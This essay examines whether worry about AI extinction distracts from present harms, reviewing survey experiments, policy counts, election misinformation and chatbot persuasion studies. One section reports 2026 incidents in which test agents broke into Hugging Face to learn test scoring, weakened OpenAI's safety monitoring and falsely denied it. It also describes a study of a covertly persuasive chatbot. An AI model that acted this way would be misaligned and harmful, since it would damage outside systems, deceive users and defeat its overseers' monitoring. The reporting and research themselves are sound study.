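Some critics of the AI safety camp think that attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms such as misinformation. This claim, called the distraction hypothesis, has little support from experiments on the public. The evidence on governments and funders also goes against a broad version of it, but a narrower version may well be true.

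### The charge

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is an editorial that the journal *Nature* published in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues 2025) summarizes two ways the editors said this could happen. Fear of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the risks are.

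Alex Hanna, of Gebru's research institute, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that AI companies justify their warnings with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example was the voluntary commitments about AI's most significant risks that executives made when they met President Biden in the summer of 2023. Hanna and Bender called the commitments toothless and thought they hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers out of wages. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,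 Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The hypothesis is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about deepfakes or biased software, and that governments, foundations and universities will give present harms less money, staff time and legislation. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, voters might keep worrying about deepfakes while a ministry moves its only AI team to work on the risk of biological weapons.

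Neither claim depends on anyone's motives, since a company can distract people without meaning to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would do it on purpose, because frightening the public about AI would probably lead to more regulation.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the claim about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

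In each study, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not explain the results.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause, "or be capable of causing," each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up probability and seriousness, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

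The table gives the average difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. A dash means the paper reports no such result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
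| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In both studies that asked about it, the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so they clearly worked. Five of the six ratings of present harms also rose, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. They had registered 69 across the three studies before collecting the data, and with so many tests a few will seem to succeed by luck.

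The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. After the same allowance, the probability of a result this large arising by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is not a good reason to dismiss the result. But the effect was small, at less than 5 percent of the range of the 1-to-10 scale, and the same people rated present harms as slightly more likely.

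Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It was also the better test, since it had more participants and each rated every outcome on the list, whereas people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen outcome of each kind. Study 3's estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points implied by the reported figures. That rules out a fall of 0.4 among Americans but not a fall of 0.1. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had none, so extinction headlines could still have had this effect in Britain.

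People in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and rated the two as about equal in impact. The similar impact ratings are surprising because American voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues the year before had rated existential scenarios as more damaging. One possible reason is that Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact would be, and that word is too mild to describe the end of humanity.

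The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, but distraction may work more slowly. McCombs and Shaw described how repeated news coverage influences which issues seem important, and a front page has limited space. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about facial recognition, and its readers can't worry about a wrongful arrest they never hear of. The experiments couldn't detect this because the extinction headlines didn't replace stories about present harms that participants would otherwise have read. The control group had also lived through a year of warnings about extinction, so the experiments compared people who had heard a good deal about it with people who had just heard a little more.

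The ratings also did not require people to choose between the two dangers. The first two studies did ask people to rank AI's effects and say whether they would support a petition for responsible AI, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people think present harms are trivial, but much weaker evidence of what people will do.

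### What institutions write, fund and study

If talk of extinction had distracted institutions, present harms should have received less attention after the warnings of spring 2023. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of this. Biden's executive order that October covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

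Their evidence on web searches and funding comes from a study Grunewald carried out in late 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring's warnings than before. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

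These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support, but they cover only a few months, and foundations often take that long to approve a grant. ChatGPT had also made all AI topics more popular, so a before-and-after comparison can't show whether funding for work on bias would have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would follow the same foundations for several years and compare those whose staff took up existential risk with those whose staff did not.

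A more recent paper, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. A language model had sorted the documents by the risks they mention and by whether they set out detailed measures against each one. A document can count in several rows of this table.

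| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
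| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fewer than 6 percent of the documents mention an AI that pursues its own goals, the central fear in the extinction debate. More than twice as many mention discrimination, and more than three times as many mention disinformation and surveillance. These figures make it hard to argue that imaginary scenarios have taken over federal AI policy.

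Hanna and Bender could reply that some of the harms they care about get little attention. Only two documents contain detailed measures on environmental harm, and only seven on inequality and jobs. But officials mentioned rogue AI about as rarely, so writing about it was not why they neglected these subjects. They wrote most often about the security of AI systems (332 documents), failures of governance (267) and unreliable products (261). Hung and colleagues suggest that risks to jobs and the environment receive little coverage because they raise questions of distribution that are hard to agree on.

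Catastrophic misuse gets more space than loss of control. If the categories of dangerous capabilities and weapons count as catastrophic risks, these risks get about as much space as disinformation. But those two categories also include lesser dangers, such as ordinary cyberattacks.

The count gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it pools six years, so it can't show whether coverage of present harms fell after 2023. The MIT team that ran the classification also warns that the language model sometimes marked documents as covering a risk when they only used governance vocabulary.

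The two camps might also compete for talent. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics and 609 mixed the two. So safety research has not displaced ethics research at these conferences, although the totals don't show which was growing faster.

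Roytburg and Miller stress how separate the ethics and safety camps are. They found that 83 percent of the collaborations they measured stayed within one camp, which suggests that few ethics researchers are leaving to write papers with safety researchers. But among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both fields. Some may have used only a single keyword from the other field in passing, but the figure still suggests that many researchers don't feel they have to choose between the two.

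### Do the two worries compete?

According to the distraction hypothesis, people who worry more about extinction worry less about present harms, much as people who buy more tea buy less coffee. Economists call such goods substitutes. Opponents of the hypothesis think the two worries are closer to complements, like printers and ink, where demand for one raises demand for the other.

One reason is that a warning about any danger from AI may make people more suspicious of AI in general. In Study 1, extinction headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing present harms too, which fits this idea. Attention is limited, but a story about extinction may replace one about football or taxes rather than one about biased software.

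Another reason is that the same rules can often reduce both kinds of risk. If a law makes companies test their models before release and report accidents, the tests could catch a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide as well as one that helps a terrorist design a virus. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared in April 2025, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear about policy had not come true either, because the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

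Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues that work on AI's present harms and work on its distant risks belong together. Decisions about a technology today can limit the choices available later, so people who study AI's distant risks need to understand how companies and governments are using it now. He thinks limited money and time favour a joint approach, because separate groups of specialists would use them less efficiently.

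Price mainly faults the Nature editorial for ignoring the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely dismiss it. He compares AI with commercial flying, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year put the risk at roughly one in ten million per flight. He thinks the acceptable risk for a technology that could end the species should be no higher. Anyone who dismisses the danger must therefore be extraordinarily sure it is not real, and he doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that sure. One objection is that this rule would let people block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts the point in general but replies that researchers' probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

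This is a good argument for paying some attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so takes no attention away from present harms. A fire brigade that buys equipment for chemical explosions has less money for house fires, but may still be right to buy it. Similarly, even if the distraction hypothesis is true, the distraction could be worthwhile if the danger is as great as Price fears.

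Some remedies for present harms do compete with remedies for extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues, who find the distraction hypothesis largely unsupported, give the example of removing biased and toxic material from AI training data. Someone worried about discrimination might make this a priority, while someone worried about losing control of AI might consider it useless. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that a law that imposed duties only once AI reached some future level of ability would do nothing about the systems people use now.

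Distraction is most plausible where an institution has to divide a fixed amount of time, money or staff. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the catastrophic risks that dominated prominent international initiatives in 2023. The paper reviews 167 papers as evidence of the harms but does not count the items on the initiatives' agendas, so the gap is a judgment, not a measurement. At least one meeting supports that judgment, since three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. If those bodies did handle them, the summit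 was part of a division of work and did not draw attention away from present harms.

How people define "safety" could have a more lasting effect. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which everyone takes the word to mean preventing future catastrophes. Under that definition, a study of a biased hiring tool would qualify for safety funding only if researchers could show that it also reduced catastrophic risk, and a government that wanted advice on AI safety would have no reason to invite experts on discrimination. Companies could talk about safety constantly while resisting rules on the products they already sell. Work on present harms would then lose funding and influence even if voters remained just as worried about those harms.

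## How has each fear fared against the evidence?

The strongest forecasts about AI misinformation were wrong about the 2024 elections. The fear of extinction has not had a comparable test, because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist today. New evidence on both fears emerged in 2026, when American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements and AI agents being tested broke into computer systems that were not part of the tests.

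### The forecasts for 2024

Nearly half the world's people could vote in a national election in 2023 or 2024, and many commentators expected AI to corrupt the results. Simon and Altay (2025) collected some of these predictions in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. One commentator foresaw a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and another said that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention.

Deepfakes did appear. The best-known American case was the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, though Biden won that primary as a write-in candidate. In India, fake videos that seemed to show two film actors endorsing a party led to police complaints, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

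But the later counts were low. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's general election, and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections. Both counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure.

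However, MacKenzie's *Polling shows most voters say they've been exposed to AI misinformation* reports that 55 percent of registered voters in an October 2024 poll said they had seen AI-made false information about the presidential election, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The poll surveyed 2,001 voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. The result is compatible with low counts of AI fakes, since millions of people can see the same fake, often in a news report that exposes it.

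Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more. They worry that alarm about AI distracts people from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. In the United States, the left raises these concerns more often than the right does, so this isn't a conservative argument.

### Supply, demand and reach

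Before the 2024 votes, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears of AI misinformation were overblown. AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but they were already easy to produce and plentiful, and most people read very few of them. The heavy consumers are a small group with strong partisan loyalties or little trust in institutions. These people can already find as many falsehoods as they want, so a larger supply would not increase consumption.

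People also have limited attention. Anyone who wants to mislead voters has to get a message in front of them, and AI does little to make that easier. Better-made misinformation has little effect if hardly anyone sees it. People now read far more reliable news than misinformation. For that to reverse, the three researchers estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news.

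Even messages that reach voters rarely change their minds. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

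The argument from demand has limits, some of which Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive news media. They also set aside the mistakes chatbots make when users want accurate answers, and low demand for falsehoods doesn't protect voters from those mistakes.

That case is now more common. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 percent planned to get political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four of the most popular ones. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, by one of those experts, reports that about 90 percent of the answers about the midterms had a material flaw. Flaws included partisan slant and links to a foreign state's news outlet as well as factual errors, so the figure doesn't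 mean that 90 percent of the answers were false.

### How far chatbots move opinions

Chatbots can answer a voter's objections one by one, and in experiments they have been much more persuasive than advertisements. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement with a political statement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. When the researchers went back to some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

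Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so the sceptics seem to have been right about personalization. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When researchers told GPT-4o to argue with facts, its accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to 60 percent, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

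Opinions of presidential candidates changed less. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Harris before the 2024 election. David Rand, who led the research, told Scientific American that the chatbots moved people by "a couple of percentage points", which he did not consider a huge effect. In the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

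Chatbots can also influence what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a real petition with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 points more likely to sign it than people who discussed something unrelated to politics. But the effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated, so a study that measures only opinions is a poor guide to how people will act.

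In all these experiments, people had agreed to talk with a chatbot about a subject the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks between August and late September 2026. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

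Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's opinions vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by an estimated 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

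One reason for the difference is that 40 percent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never came across the subject, but this explains only part of it. The instructions increased the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by about 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people they reached was about 0.034 divided by 0.51, or 0.07, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

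Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. But a company could go further than the researchers did, for example by training its model to persuade. Velez and colleagues also note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Coefficient Giving, through which Dustin Moskovitz has funded much of the AI safety camp, paid for the experiment. That may matter to readers who think the camp plays down present harms, but the researchers registered their main analyses in advance, which left them less room to favour a result.

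### Feeling fooled in the 2026 midterms

AI advertisements became an ordinary part of American campaigning in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their allies spent nearly $80 million broadcasting them, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that nearly all the uses of AI were attacks on opponents. In Texas, a Republican group paid for a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, wearing a dress and singing a parody.

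Most political consultants in both parties did not endorse making an entire advertisement with AI without telling the public, though Republicans were somewhat more accepting of it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20 percent of Republican consultants thought it ethical, compared with 11 percent of Democratic ones.

In a Scripps News and Talker Research poll that October, 43 percent of voters said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). An earlier version of Rafferty's article had 40 percent in its headline. The poll measures what voters believe happened to them. Those who were still fooled when polled could not have known it, and others may have mistaken a genuine advertisement for a fake.

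Even if an advertisement fools people, it may not change their votes. A Texan Republican might have believed for a day that Talarico really sang in a dress, but if he was always going to vote Republican, the deception did not affect his vote. To measure the advertisement's effect on votes, researchers would have to show it to a random group of people and compare their choices with those of people who had not seen it.

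A study at Utah Valley University provides better evidence for the fear of misinformation. The researchers made several deepfakes and found that they could sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. But real political advertisements have little effect on voters, so a deepfake that was only as persuasive as one would also have little effect.

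A fake's emotional effect can persist even when viewers recognise it as fake, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). But fakes may also reduce support for the campaigns that use them. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI materials, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*. People are poor at predicting their own votes, though, particularly when the candidate belongs to their own party.

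Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worried more about bad actors dismissing real evidence as a deepfake than about AI duping people. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that politicians didn't need AI for this. Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a genuine recording of him, years before ChatGPT. Simon and his colleagues thought such denials depended more on partisanship and trust than on technology. This version of the fear is harder to test than the forecasts for 2024, because researchers can count fakes more easily than true things that people refused to believe.

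### Why survival so far is weak evidence

AI has not caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about whether it will. People who fear extinction generally expect it to come from systems much more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Both they and the sceptics expected humanity to survive until 2026, so its survival does not favour either view. A record of survival is also bound to look reassuring, because no one would be left to observe an extinction.

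People who fear misinformation can likewise say that 2024 was too early and that the dangerous tools are still to come. If this reply is fair for extinction, it is fair for deepfakes. But if no event could weaken a fear, no event can support it either. The best way to test either fear is to look for smaller events that should happen first if the fear is justified.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ideas behind the usual fear of extinction. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a harmful or pointless one. The other is that many different goals give a system the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If this is right, capable systems should sometimes take steps nobody asked for because those steps help them finish a task, and they should become harder to contain as they improve.

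### What the incidents of 2026 added

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

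Governments also found that AI was becoming much better at breaking into computers. In April, a model beat a small, weakly defended test network at Britain's AI Security Institute for the first time. By December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

After these events, sceptics can no longer say that AI systems overstep their limits only in thought experiments and staged laboratory tests. The agents at Hugging Face harmed an outside company while trying to get something as trivial as information about a score, which is roughly what the theory of shared sub-goals predicts.

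But the incidents don't show that extinction is likely. They and the British tests are much stronger evidence for a risk of serious cyberattacks. The agents in the incidents do not appear to have pursued power or survival for its own sake, and investigators could reconstruct much of what they had done. In the British tests, the models had their safeguards off, no human defenders opposed them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. To cause extinction, a system would also have to keep control while people tried to take it back, and have some means of killing nearly everyone. Neither the incidents nor the tests gave evidence about whether a system could do either.

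People can fit the same events to either camp's view. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", which fits the view that stronger systems will do worse. California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. That allegation is closer to the ethics camp's view that companies, not their machines, are responsible for the harm.

### A frequent harm and a rare one

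Some people try to settle which fear deserves more attention by comparing expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by damage. Suppose that false medical advice from AI kills 2,000 people a year, or 40,000 over 20 years, and that extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive. These figures are invented, as are the probabilities in the table.

| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Expected deaths from extinction | Compared with 40,000 deaths from false advice |
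|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 50 times smaller |
| 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 200 times larger |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 20,000 times larger |

For anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 1 in 200,000, the expected deaths from extinction exceed those from false advice. The expected loss from extinction is larger still if we count the future generations who would never be born.

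Nobody can measure the probability of extinction from AI. Researchers could estimate deaths from false advice by studying medical records, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions or great uncertainty, and may give only a very broad range. The probabilities in the table differ by a factor of a million, about as much as the survey estimates that Grace and colleagues described.

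Expected harm also doesn't show where money would do the most good. Suppose one programme would halve the deaths from false advice, saving 20,000 people, and another for the same price would cut the chance of extinction by a hundredth of its size. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the second programme saves 80,000 lives on average. If it is 1 in 10,000, the second programme saves 8,000 and is the worse choice. Well-informed people could easily disagree that much about the chance of extinction, and they would have no good way to check whether the second programme had worked.

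### How damaged knowledge could feed a catastrophe

These comparisons treat misinformation and extinction as separate dangers, as leading figures have done. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake and distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

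Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. Decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden, overwhelming disaster. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

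In her illustration, set in 2040, deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer believe official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI system had any of this as a goal or was powerful enough to cause it alone.

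One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen but gives no reason to think it probable. Hidden persuasion and political advertising also have weak effects, which makes the scenario's account of mass manipulation less convincing but matters less to its account of lost trust.

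In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that present AI may be a "risk factor", meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe from another source more likely or leaves people less able to respond. This claim doesn't require small harms to cause a collapse by themselves. The standard example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They argue that AI can act as a risk factor by changing who holds power and by damaging the information people rely on.

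For example, if many people think a genuine video of a health official is a deepfake, they may ignore a warning that would have contained an outbreak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people in the next 20 years is 1 percent, and that widespread distrust raises it to 1.1 percent. That increase means 100,000 more expected deaths, two and a half times the 40,000 from false medical advice in the earlier example. The worst effect of misinformation could therefore be to make a different catastrophe more likely.

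On this view, someone who cares only about catastrophe still has a reason to care about public knowledge. But the two fears remain partly separate, because a sufficiently powerful system might cause a decisive catastrophe even in a well-informed society. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different precautions for each kind of risk. The most advanced systems would be under central, international oversight, much like the controls on nuclear weapons, while a network of separate bodies would watch for smaller harms building up in particular parts of society.

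## Why did "misinformation" become a partisan word in American AI policy?

"Misinformation" became a partisan word because American leaders came to disagree about who should police falsehoods, and the dispute was already bitter when ChatGPT appeared. Voters in both parties are still about equally likely to worry about deepfakes. But Republican leaders have for years described policies against misinformation as censorship of conservatives, and in 2025 the Trump administration told a federal agency to delete the word from its guidance on AI risks.

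Pew's polling shows that Democratic and Republican voters split between 2018 and 2021 over whether the government should restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information. Support rose from 40 to 65 percent among Democrats and fell from 37 to 28 percent among Republicans.

### Before the chatbots

During the pandemic and the 2020 election, which came between those two polls, social media companies removed or labelled many more posts than before. Some of their decisions were serious mistakes. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter's chief executive soon called the block a mistake, and other newspapers later authenticated many of the emails. In early 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It dropped the rule that May,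 when more scientists were taking a possible laboratory accident seriously. Conservatives had made both claims more often than liberals, so they had some reason to think the companies' mistakes were biased against them.

In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its existing work against falsehoods spread by foreign states and human smugglers. Officials said the board would have no power over Americans' speech, but they explained it poorly, and its director had publicly cast doubt on the Hunter Biden laptop story. Republicans compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department suspended it after three weeks and abolished it in August.

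Conservatives charged that officials, who may not censor people themselves, were getting companies to do it for them. Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration on this ground. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw the case out because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the removals they complained of, so it did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion.

Democrats replied that Republicans had made the same kind of request. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing, Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, entered news articles into the record. They reported that Twitter had kept a database of Republican requests to remove posts, and that the first Trump administration had asked Facebook to take down posts about toppling statues. The articles suggest that both parties pressed the platforms, though they don't show that both did so equally.

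Researchers who study misinformation also came under attack. Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024) that critics had called these researchers "unelected arbiters of truth", and replied that the fight against misinformation was "valid, warranted and urgently required". Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, a group that included several of the same people, had already argued in *Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy* that democracy needs a shared body of knowledge, including justified trust in elections, and that organised campaigns were undermining it. They saw the attacks on their field as the latest case in a long history of interested parties discrediting scientists.

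Tobacco companies did deceive the public about smoking for decades, as American courts have confirmed. But the courts had years and the companies' own files, while Twitter judged the laptop story within hours. The researchers' reply is convincing about the harm that falsehoods do, but less convincing about who should decide a disputed case quickly, which was the conservatives' complaint.

### Biased enforcement or unequal sharing?

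Conservatives could also point to numbers, because platforms suspended them more often. But a count of suspensions can't show bias by itself. Suppose a platform suspends half of all users who repeatedly share false stories, whatever their politics. If 200 of every 1,000 conservatives do this and 50 of every 1,000 liberals, the platform will suspend 100 conservatives and 25 liberals, a ratio of four to one under a neutral rule. If it suspended 60 percent of the conservative offenders and 40 percent of the liberal ones, the ratio would be six to one. Anyone looking for bias has to know how often each side broke the rule. (These figures are invented.)

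*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes how Mosleh's team tracked 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. But in the month before the election, the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the Biden group.

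Because people who judge which sites are "low-quality" may lean left, the team had the 60 sites rated by politically balanced groups of ordinary people as well as by eight professional fact-checkers, and the result held. Even Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to government pressure on platforms, accepted that the study cast doubt on the claim by JD Vance, then Trump's running mate, that political bias explained the difference. But the team rated websites rather than individual claims, and a low-quality website sometimes publishes a true story. Twitter also suspended people for reasons other than spreading falsehoods. David Rand, another of the researchers, said that the users did not represent Americans in general, and the team did not rule out some bias by the platforms.

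A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers rather than professionals attach corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts during the study period, and only 13 met this standard.

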